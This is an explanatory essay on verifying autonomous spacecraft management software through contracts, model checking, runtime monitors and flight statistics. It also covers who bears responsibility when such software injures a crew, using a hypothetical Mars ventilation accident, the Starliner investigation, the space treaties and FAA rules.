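An assume-guarantee contract states precisely what a component will do as long as certain conditions hold. The vehicle system manager (VSM) depends strongly on correct behaviour at every level below it, and NASA planned to use contracts between the levels to assess the system as a whole (Badger, 2023, *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft*).

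An invented contract for the VSM's power planning could have two lines:

Assume: the batteries hold at least 99% of the energy that the power manager forecasts.

Guarantee: every load has power when the schedule says it should, until the eclipse ends.

In the earlier example of an eclipse with a crew aboard, the forecast of usable energy after the loss of one battery string was 2,200 Wh, and the new schedule needed 2,158 Wh. If the forecast is 1% too high, the batteries still hold 2,178 Wh and the schedule works. But if the batteries have aged and hold 5% less than forecast, they have only 2,090 Wh, which is 68 Wh too little. The usable energy then runs out about two minutes before sunlight returns.

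The VSM has not broken its contract, because the contract requires the guarantee to hold only when the assumption is true. The crew could therefore lose power even if an engineer had proved that the planner always meets this contract.

A spacecraft therefore needs to check the assumptions during the flight. In Badger and colleagues' framework, each component can check data as it arrives and check its own results before passing them on. If an assumption fails, the component can stop and report the problem, or switch to a fallback that keeps the safety guarantees but gives up some performance. If a result fails its check, the component can try to correct it.

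In the eclipse example, the voltage might show early on that the batteries are draining too fast. The planner could then extend the pause in carbon dioxide removal from 15 minutes to 20, which would reduce the energy needed to 2,083 Wh, just within the 2,090 Wh available.

This contract would not protect the exercising astronauts unless it also included the assumption that the crew produces no more carbon dioxide than four people at rest. Writing contracts lets reviewers see and question the assumptions, but someone still has to think of each one.

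### Combining contracts and checking them in flight

Contracts are most useful when one component's assumptions match another's guarantees. For example, the VSM's assumption about the energy forecast should also be a guarantee in the power manager's contract, so that the team building the power manager has to prove it. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) uses a software tool called Pacti to combine contracts for individual components into one for a whole system, including a spacecraft on a rendezvous mission.

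This could have revealed mistakes sooner for Gateway's engineers, who had only simplified versions of the other managers to test against. Dabney and colleagues note that most significant software faults enter a project early but are found late, when they cost much more to fix.

*Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) describes two uses of contracts. The first is during development, when engineers would write a simplified model of the software in a mathematical language called TLA+. A model checker would search the states the model could reach for any that broke a contract. This can reveal a deadlock, for example, in which the VSM waits for a module manager to confirm a command while the manager waits for the VSM. Ordinary tests can easily miss such a problem because it may depend on exact timing.

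Model checking is exhaustive only within its model, so it can miss a mistake in the flight code that the simplified model does not contain. The number of states can also become unmanageable. With 24 loads that are each either on or off, there are nearly 16.8 million combinations, and including battery charge and time adds more states. Dabney's team judged that a complete check during flight would be impractical, although software might check a limited number of steps ahead.

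In flight, a monitor called R2U2 would check the contracts against live data. Its formulas can include time limits, such as "a backup pump must start within 60 seconds". Researchers have proved that R2U2 evaluates its formulas correctly, but the proof can't show that engineers chose the right formulas.

That choice is difficult in practice. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls writing the specifications the biggest bottleneck in this kind of monitoring. During SpaceX's first operational crewed launch, in November 2020, three temperature sensors on propellant heaters gave readings outside their limits. Dabney and colleagues report that the heaters were working properly and the limit was too strict. A person recognised the false alarm, but a VSM with the same limit might have shut the heaters down.

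Even a clearly written requirement can be hard to turn into a check. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a navigation computer that must switch to a star tracker if it loses a satellite signal for more than 12.8 seconds. A monitor can't test this until someone, or a tool like the one in the paper, identifies the software variable that counts the seconds.

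There is still little evidence that contracts would make a VSM safer. In the two simulated experiments by Badger and colleagues, the checks quickly found errors while engineers were assembling the system. The Gateway team described its own results in 2023 as preliminary. NASA has since effectively cancelled Gateway, so these contracts may never run on a crewed spacecraft.

### How many flights would prove it

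A record of safe flights could show that the software is safe without anyone having to foresee every fault, but it would have to be very long. Spaceflight Now reports the auditors' loss-of-crew thresholds for the first two Artemis landings as about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. These thresholds cover death from any cause, so software can account for only part of the risk.

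If each flight has an independent chance p of killing the crew, the chance of n flights in a row without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of p or more with 95% confidence, engineers need enough safe flights that such a run would happen no more than 5% of the time at that level of risk:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a risk of 1 in 40, this gives n = 118.3, which rounds up to 119 flights. The last column below uses a rate of one crewed Moon mission every six months, which The Planetary Society reports is NASA's goal.

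| Risk to rule out | Flights needed without a loss | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 (threshold for the whole mission) | 89 | 45 years |
| 1 in 40 (threshold for operations at the Moon) | 119 | 60 years |
| 1 in 70 (the space shuttle's actual record) | 209 | 105 years |
| 1 in 400 | 1,197 | 600 years |

The last row matters most for a VSM. If designers allowed software to account for a tenth of the risk at the Moon, its share would be 1 in 400. A single loss would also mean many more flights were needed, with 188 required to show that the risk was below 1 in 40. A major software update could make earlier flights less relevant.

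Analysis can get further by dividing the risk into parts that engineers can study separately. At the space station's average rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five faults requiring urgent diagnosis. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a VSM mishandles one in 100 of these in a way that could kill the crew, and that the astronauts rescue the situation half the time. The risk is then about

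5 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/40

A VSM that handled 99% of urgent faults correctly would therefore account for all the risk the lunar threshold allows, even with a fairly capable crew as backup. Reducing that risk to 1 in 400 without relying more on the crew would require a VSM that mishandled no more than one urgent fault in 1,000.

By the same formula, engineers would need 2,995 simulated faults without a fatal mistake to support that figure with 95% confidence. They could run that many in days. But the result would apply only to faults like those in the simulator, and it would not show whether the crew could recover from half of the failures. Engineers would still need flights to find where the simulator is wrong.

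### What the uncrewed landings will leave out

A test flight is most useful for showing that software is safe when the spacecraft closely matches the one that will carry people. Engineers call this principle "test like you fly". The uncrewed demonstrations of the two lunar landers will depart from this principle in several ways, according to audit passages quoted by SpacePolicyOnline.

| What the demonstrations need not include | Lander | What they may therefore fail to reveal |
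|---|---|---|
| Life support | Both | Damage from lunar dust to seals and filters |
| Airlocks | Both | Problems with the equipment on the Moon |
| Lift to the surface | Starship | Whether it works when the lander is tilted |
| Ascent to orbit | Starship | Problems after lift-off and the first engine firing |
| Return and docking | Both | Problems in the complete journey back to the crew's ride home |
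| Full propellant load | Both | Problems with refuelling on the scale a crewed landing needs |

NASA officials told the auditors that they had left life support out of the test flights after carefully weighing risk, cost and schedule. That may be reasonable for a test of landing, since engineers can test air systems on Earth. However, the flights will provide almost no evidence about software that manages a cabin, because without an air system they can't test how well it balances air, heat and power.

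Artemis III could fill part of this gap. NASA plans for the mission's crew to practise living and working with the lander test vehicles in Earth orbit in 2027. This can expose problems that appear only when people are aboard, but the mission won't include lunar dust or a sloping surface.

### Why learned components are harder to bound

Engineers can list the faults, connections and limits in a hand-written model, and a reviewer can ask why something is missing. After the water-analyser trial, engineers could trace a wrong diagnosis to the buffer container missing from the model and add it. They could then rerun the old tests to see whether the change had broken anything.

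It is harder to show that a neural network is safe. A neural network is a component made of many simple calculations whose settings come from training. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* gives three reasons for the difficulty. A network can have millions of settings, it usually has no formal specification, and a small change in its surroundings can change its output. If a network misses an overheating battery, engineers can add similar cases to the training data, but retraining may also change how it responds to other batteries.

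Full coverage under NASA's rule would also give engineers almost no evidence of how the network will respond to an unfamiliar reading. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of inputs can exercise nearly all of it.

One way around the problem is to limit how much the rest of the spacecraft depends on the network. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* describes analysing a system without its network, then working out how the network must behave for the whole system to be safe. In the eclipse example, the schedule has 42 Wh to spare out of 2,200 Wh, so it would fail if a network overestimated the battery charge by more than about 2%. Engineers can calculate this limit without understanding how the network works, but they still have to show that the network stays within it.

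Engineers can also put a simpler program between a learned component and the equipment. The slides *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* argue that current methods can't certify highly complex autonomous systems to the level aerospace requires, and propose a monitor that checks contracts while the system runs. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI on CubeSats, which are small uncrewed satellites. Its monitor has to intercept the AI's decisions and check them against formal safety rules within a few milliseconds, on a processor that uses less than a watt.

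This approach suits planning, because a schedule is much easier to check than to find. A language model or a program trained by trial and error could propose a power schedule, and a short conventional program could add up the energy and reject any schedule that broke a limit. Engineers would then have to certify the short program to the highest standard but could accept more uncertainty about the planner.

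A monitor that checks the software's decisions works less well for diagnosis. It can add up watt-hours, but it can't easily determine whether a strange reading comes from a failing pump or a faulty sensor. It also needs a safe alternative when it rejects a decision, because blocking every plan during an emergency would leave the crew with no plan.

### Testing software without giving it control

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to test its autonomy software, Solo, in two stages. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that Solo will first run in "shadow mode" on the DeepSpace-2 spacecraft, making decisions while people keep control. AstroForge then intends to fly Autonomy-1 in early 2027 without sending it any commands after it separates from its rocket.

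DeepSpace-2 does not appear to have flown yet. AstroForge's website labels it a 2027 launch, but the text below the label still gives the fourth quarter of 2026. If it launches in 2027, the company will have little time to learn from it before Autonomy-1, unless that mission is also delayed.

Shadow mode would be a good test for a VSM, whether engineers had written its models by hand or trained them, because a mistake would not endanger anyone. A VSM that made a new schedule every five minutes would also give engineers about 105,000 schedules a year to compare with what controllers did.

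Most of those schedules would be routine, though, because urgent faults are rare. Shadow mode also can't show the full consequences of a different decision. If the VSM would have shut down a pump that controllers kept running, every later reading would reflect the controllers' choice.

Autonomy-1 would remove that limitation by having the software handle the results of its own decisions. A success would provide valuable evidence about running an empty spacecraft for a long time without help, but much less about running an occupied one.

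### Crews and controllers are not proven either

Supporters of autonomy can reply that nobody has shown with 95% confidence that astronauts and flight controllers meet these standards, and that no flight director has had to complete 1,197 missions without a loss. NASA requires a human-error analysis to show that an accidental action won't cause a catastrophe, but this falls far short of proving that a crew will diagnose 999 faults in 1,000. In the water-analyser trial, the astronauts caught only three of four malfunctions.

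The reply is partly fair. A VSM shouldn't have to be perfect if the alternative is a tired crew waiting 40 minutes for an answer from Earth. Requiring certainty only of the software could leave astronauts with the more dangerous option.

But there are good reasons to ask for more evidence about software than about human controllers. Controllers have decades of experience with real spacecraft, and a VSM has none with a crew aboard. People also check one another and bring different knowledge to a problem, which identical copies of a program can't do.

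Comparing a VSM with a crew would be more practical than proving absolutely that it is safe. Engineers could give the same simulated faults, with the same signal delay, to a crew working with decision aids and to a VSM acting alone. If one handled 80% of them safely and the other 90%, about 200 faults for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At four hours per fault, the crewed simulations would take 800 hours, which several crews could share. People who built neither the VSM nor its models should devise the faults, so that the test includes problems its designers did not expect.

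## Who answers for a decision the machine made

A VSM could eventually injure an astronaut even if it outperforms astronauts in simulations. Software can't be punished or fired, so investigators would have to look for the people whose choices led to the injury. In the following hypothetical accident, the software does not malfunction.

A ship that an American company built and operates for NASA is orbiting Mars with four astronauts aboard. A battery string fails during an eclipse. The VSM has to save energy, so it follows its ranking of loads, which puts a 200 W specimen freezer above the 60 W fans in the sleeping quarters. Engineers wrote the ranking for periods when the ship was empty, and nobody changed it when the crew boarded. A display shows the commander a notice that "ventilation group 3" will shut off in five minutes unless someone objects. The commander is busy with the failed battery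 and lets the time run out.

Warm breath doesn't rise in weightlessness, so without a fan carbon dioxide collects around a sleeper's face. A Canadian astronaut breathes this air for 40 minutes and suffers a lasting injury.

### The commander and the flight director

The International Space Station has the most detailed rules on a commander's authority. Its partners agreed a code of conduct for crews, which the United States also adopted as a federal regulation. The commander leads the crew, is responsible for their safety and must keep the flight director informed about the state of the station. The commander normally follows instructions from the flight director, who runs the mission from the ground. In an emergency, the commander can reorganise the crew's work without waiting for permission.

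A separate US regulation covers NASA missions that don't involve the station. It gives the commander authority to do whatever they judge necessary for the safety of everyone aboard. The commander of the Mars ship would therefore have had the right to keep the fans running.

A person who has the right to stop something isn't automatically to blame for failing to stop it. The commander had a working veto and five minutes to use it, but the display didn't show the sleeping quarters or the person in them. If it had, the commander would be much more responsible.

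With a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, the flight director would have learned about the fans 20 minutes after they stopped. An instruction to restart them would have arrived after 40 minutes, when the astronaut was already hurt. The flight director could still share responsibility for an earlier mistake, because flight controllers help write mission rules and could have checked the VSM's settings when the crew boarded.

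### The engineers and the company

The programmers could say that their code correctly implemented the ranking, and the engineers who wrote the ranking could say that it was right for an empty ship. The mistake was that nobody changed the ranking between the two phases of the mission, so responsibility depends mainly on whose job that was. If the company had given the job to nobody, its managers would be more responsible for the failure than any engineer.

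The injured astronaut might be able to sue the company in an American court, arguing, for example, that the design was defective or the warning inadequate. The company might reply that NASA had approved the design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court set out a defence of this kind for military contractors. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of.

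Courts have disagreed about whether the defence extends to civilian equipment. NASA also now prefers contracts in which the company designs the vehicle and the agency buys a service. The defence would be harder to use under these contracts, because when NASA specifies less, a company has less basis for claiming that it followed NASA's specifications.

The space station's partners have agreed not to sue one another for most damage, and they require their contractors to make the same promise. These cross-waivers don't prevent an injured person from claiming for bodily harm. A Mars mission involving several countries would probably have a similar agreement.

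### Who signs for the risk at NASA

A NASA directive on health and medical decisions (2025) defines accepting a risk as agreeing to a change in the level of risk and "taking the responsibility for the potential outcome" of any increase. The directive was due to expire in August 2026, but its definition describes well what signing off on a risk is supposed to mean.

For most new vehicles that take crews beyond low Earth orbit, the official who accepts the risk is the head of NASA's exploration directorate. Under the 2024 rules set out by Bayt, this person must also endorse every waiver. A waiver of one of the technical requirements, such as crew override, needs the agreement of four more officials or their delegates:

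- the chief of safety and mission assurance
- the chief engineer
- the chief health and medical officer
- the director of Johnson Space Center.

The health officer has a particularly strong role in a case like the hypothetical one. Under the 2025 directive, more junior medical officials could approve a waiver that left the risk unchanged or reduced it, but only the health officer could decide on a waiver that increased the risk or involved a high-consequence event in life support.

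Certification is a separate decision, and NASA's documents name two different officials for it. The 2023 NASA standard names the Administrator, who leads the agency. Bayt names the Associate Administrator, a senior official under the Administrator. Both appear to be correct, because they apply to different vehicles.

The 2023 standard took its definition from NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), which a standards catalogue lists as current. That directive still governs Orion, so the Administrator certifies the capsule, its rocket and their ground systems. The Associate Administrator certifies lunar landers and the other vehicles under Bayt's rules. An astronaut who transfers from Orion to a lander therefore depends on both officials' decisions. The space station and Russia's Soyuz capsule need neither certificate, because NASA approves them under older procedures.

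The certificate covers a design and the kinds of mission it is meant for. Before each flight, officials must also certify that the actual vehicle is ready and that the crew will use it within those limits. If a later change, such as a new version of the VSM, makes the crew less safe, the programme manager must ask for certification again.

NASA employees and contractors who disagree can also ask for a formal dissent, which is recorded and moves up through the levels of management. If a health dispute reaches the top unresolved, the Administrator may hear it.

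These procedures work best for risks that someone has noticed. If an engineer had asked to leave the fans at the bottom of the ranking while people were aboard, NASA would have a signed waiver. In the invented case nobody asked, so nobody signed for that decision. The head of the exploration directorate would still be accountable for accepting the mission's remaining risk, but could truthfully say that the ranking never came up.

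### How NASA and Boeing divided the responsibility for Starliner

The investigation into Starliner's 2024 flight shows how NASA has recently treated responsibility for a vehicle that a company built. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), Isaacman wrote that NASA bore "a considerable portion of the responsibility and accountability." Boeing had built the spacecraft, he wrote, but NASA had approved variances from its requirements, agreed to fly it, managed the contract, launched the crew and made the decisions after docking.

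According to The Space Review, the investigators identified three organisational root causes. Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering, which left thrusters operating outside the range they had been qualified for. NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the programme and never learned enough about the spacecraft. NASA's commercial crew programme wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted greater risk.

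The second cause is the most relevant to VSM. In SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), Isaacman says that NASA's limited involvement left it without the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". An agency in that position could certify a VSM without knowing that the system's ranking of loads was designed for a ship with no crew aboard.

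A broader contractual right to see Boeing's data would not have been enough on its own. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that the agency had a limited right to see Boeing's flight-simulator training data but didn't use it. As a result, NASA never fully analysed failures in the simulations.

The people debating how to bring the astronauts home also became confused about who had to prove what. Some people investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One said that opposing the optimists felt like "pushing a rock uphill". These interviewees had a formal right to dissent, but evidently still found it hard.

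NASA's safety panel found that, on the Starliner flight, it was unclear for too long who was responsible for the risk and who had the authority to decide. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, its members say that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after docking, which would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. Instead, the commercial crew programme at first investigated itself. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, and auditors blamed ambiguous rules for the delay.

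Isaacman's candour is useful, but he took office in December 2025, well after the flight, and it is easier to accept responsibility for an institution than for one's own decision. At the press conference, he promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details. He also said that the leadership failures reached as high as Bill Nelson, the Administrator at the time of the mission.

In a statement, Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made technical and cultural changes, but it did not address how much of the responsibility was its own. Boeing's contract has a fixed price, so the company has had to absorb most of the more than $2 billion in extra costs. The auditors questioned $127.9 million of NASA's payments to Boeing. Howell's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) reports that NASA agreed to delay payments until Starliner has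 its human-rating certificate.

### What governments owe under the space treaties

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Each country must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do there. The United States would therefore have to answer to other countries for the Mars ship, whether NASA or the company was operating it.

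The meaning of continuing supervision is less clear when a ship is out of contact for two or three weeks. Eurasia Review argues that Article VI doesn't require constant control from Earth or any particular design for autonomy. On this view, a government could supervise a VSM by approving its limits before launch and checking its decisions when contact resumes. This interpretation is reasonable, but no international court has tested it on a spacecraft run by software.

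Compensation comes under a separate agreement, the Liability Convention of 1972. The launching state, which may be the country that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the launch site, is liable under these rules:

| What happens | What the convention provides |
|---|---|
| A spacecraft causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight | The launching state pays, even if nobody was at fault (Article II) |
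| A spacecraft damages another country's spacecraft, or hurts people aboard it | The launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault (Article III) |
| A spacecraft hurts the launching state's own nationals | The convention does not apply (Article VII) |
| A spacecraft hurts foreigners who are taking part in its operation | The convention does not apply (Article VII) |

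The exclusions in the last two rows cover most crews. An American astronaut on the Mars ship would be a national of the launching state, and the Canadian would be a foreigner helping to operate the ship. Article III wouldn't help either of them, because it covers damage that one country's spacecraft does to another's, and the injured astronaut was hurt by their own ship.

The result could be different if another country had launched the sleeping module separately. If the American ship's VSM cut off the module's air, Article III might cover a passenger there who had no part in operating the ship. The passenger's government would have to make the claim and prove fault, which the convention does not define. That government could argue that leaving the ranking unchanged was negligent. The United States could reply that its engineers had followed every approved procedure.

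The gap makes sense because the convention was mainly meant to protect people who had no say in a launch, such as those living under a falling satellite. Crews rely instead on contracts, employers and national courts, so an injured astronaut's protection depends heavily on whom they work for and what they signed.

### Paying passengers in the United States

Private passengers have signed away more rights than most. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries, and its *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) introduced informed consent for passengers. An operator must tell passengers in writing about known hazards, warn them that there may be unknown ones, and describe its vehicle's safety record. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions before they give written consent and waive claims against the US government.

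The operator must also tell passengers that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Ground Based Space Matters' *Space Safety Certifications* notes that NASA's human-rating certificate is not the same as the FAA certification an airliner needs. The two come under different laws and use different standards. A passenger on a capsule that NASA has certified for its own astronauts could easily assume that the government has certified it as safe for passengers too.

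The FAA does require an operator to provide an atmosphere that keeps people alive and conscious in every inhabited area. The operator or crew must monitor and control its carbon dioxide and ventilation, or show the FAA that another method is equally safe. A company that wanted a VSM to handle the monitoring and control alone might have to use the second option. The fans in the invented case would be hard to defend under this rule.

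However, eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006) applies the crew rules to vehicles whose operators have an FAA licence or permit. The FAA does not license what a spacecraft does between launch and re-entry, so a private ship spending months at Mars would be outside its normal authority for most of the trip. That is hard to reconcile with the treaty's requirement for continuing supervision.

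Congress has also limited the FAA's power to write new safety rules to protect the people aboard. The limit, which the industry calls the "learning period", runs until 1 January 2028 under the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. It is meant to let companies gain experience before regulators set the rules. The FAA can act sooner against a design or practice that has seriously injured or killed someone, or has created a high risk of doing so. The first rule specific to VSMs could therefore come after the first serious accident.

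### Blame for the person nearest the controls

An investigation of the Mars accident might well conclude that the commander failed to use the veto. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation and the organisations that built it.

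One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them drew attention away from how the automation had shaped the situation.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of watching a machine work.

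After the Mir collision, Russian officials were quick to blame the commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, although managers had asked for the test that led to it without giving him the information to do it safely. Tsibliyev later complained about the search for a scapegoat.

A good reply to Elish is that if a whole system is responsible for an accident, each person in it can say the real decision was made elsewhere. Giving one person final authority prevents this. A ship's captain answers for the ship even while asleep, and so has a strong reason to make sure whoever is on watch knows what to do. The confusion over Starliner supports this view, because the lack of a clear decision-maker made disagreements harder to resolve.

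These arguments conflict mainly if the person with final authority must also be the one nearest the controls. NASA could make a named official responsible for the limits on a VSM and judge the commander separately, by whether they had enough information, enough time and a working way to intervene. The commander in the invented case had the time and the veto, but not the information. Most of the responsibility would then fall on the people who left the ranking unchanged and those who designed the vague warning.

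A named official could become a crumple zone too. Someone who signs for thousands of rules can't examine each one, and might have left NASA years before a Mars crew gets hurt. It would make more sense for several people to each sign for a smaller group of rules they understand, with one official responsible for making sure the groups leave no gaps. Someone should also have to sign again when a crew boards, because that is when the fans became dangerous.

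### Records that would let investigators reconstruct the decision

None of this is possible unless investigators can find out what happened. For each choice that software makes by itself, Eurasia Review wants a record of the rule, the sensor data, the software version and the resources available at the time. A VSM with people aboard would need a few more:

| What investigators need to know | Records that would help |
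|---|---|
| What condition the ship was in | Sensor readings, test results and suspected faults, with times |
| Why the fans went off | The energy forecast, the ranking of loads and all the limits in force |
| Whether there was a better plan | A complete copy of the planning problem, so that engineers can solve it again |
| What the commander could have known | The exact display, when it appeared and how the crew responded |
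| How much authority the VSM had | Every change to its settings, especially when the crew boarded |
| Who approved the ranking | The names of the authors and reviewers, their reasons, and any objections |

The copy of the planning problem would be especially valuable because engineers could solve it again with the fans protected. They could then show that the ship could have preserved its battery charge without putting the astronaut's air at risk. The fans would have used 40 Wh over 40 minutes, and switching off the 200 W freezer for 12 minutes would have saved the same amount. For a learned component, engineers would also need the exact trained version and any random numbers it used, or they might get a different answer.

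Part of the last row of the table is already normal practice. The 2025 NASA directive recommends that the file on a waiver include the reasons for it, the change in risk, the experts consulted, any concerns they raised, and the name and role of the official who accepted the risk. But a load ranking that never needed a waiver would have no such file, so NASA would have to require one for every rule that lets a VSM reduce life support.

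Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A ship that recorded 2,500 readings every second, about as many as Orion's diagnostic system monitored, would produce 864 megabytes a day at four bytes per reading, or about 950 gigabytes over three years. That would fit on an ordinary computer drive, although a spacecraft's drive would have to survive radiation. The ship could keep everything on board and send home only the records investigators ask for.

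According to *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner*, a summary of the investigation, Starliner's earlier test flights sent data at low rates and lacked onboard storage, so engineers had too little information to diagnose its problems. Bayt's rules now require a plan for collecting, storing and analysing data throughout a crewed system's life, but leave the details to each programme.

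Investigators also need permission to use the records. NASA published the Starliner report with many technical details blacked out, partly to protect Boeing's proprietary information. A company might also want to protect the model and rankings inside its VSM. Before the ship left Earth, NASA would need a contract guaranteeing access to the records for investigators and the injured astronaut's lawyers.
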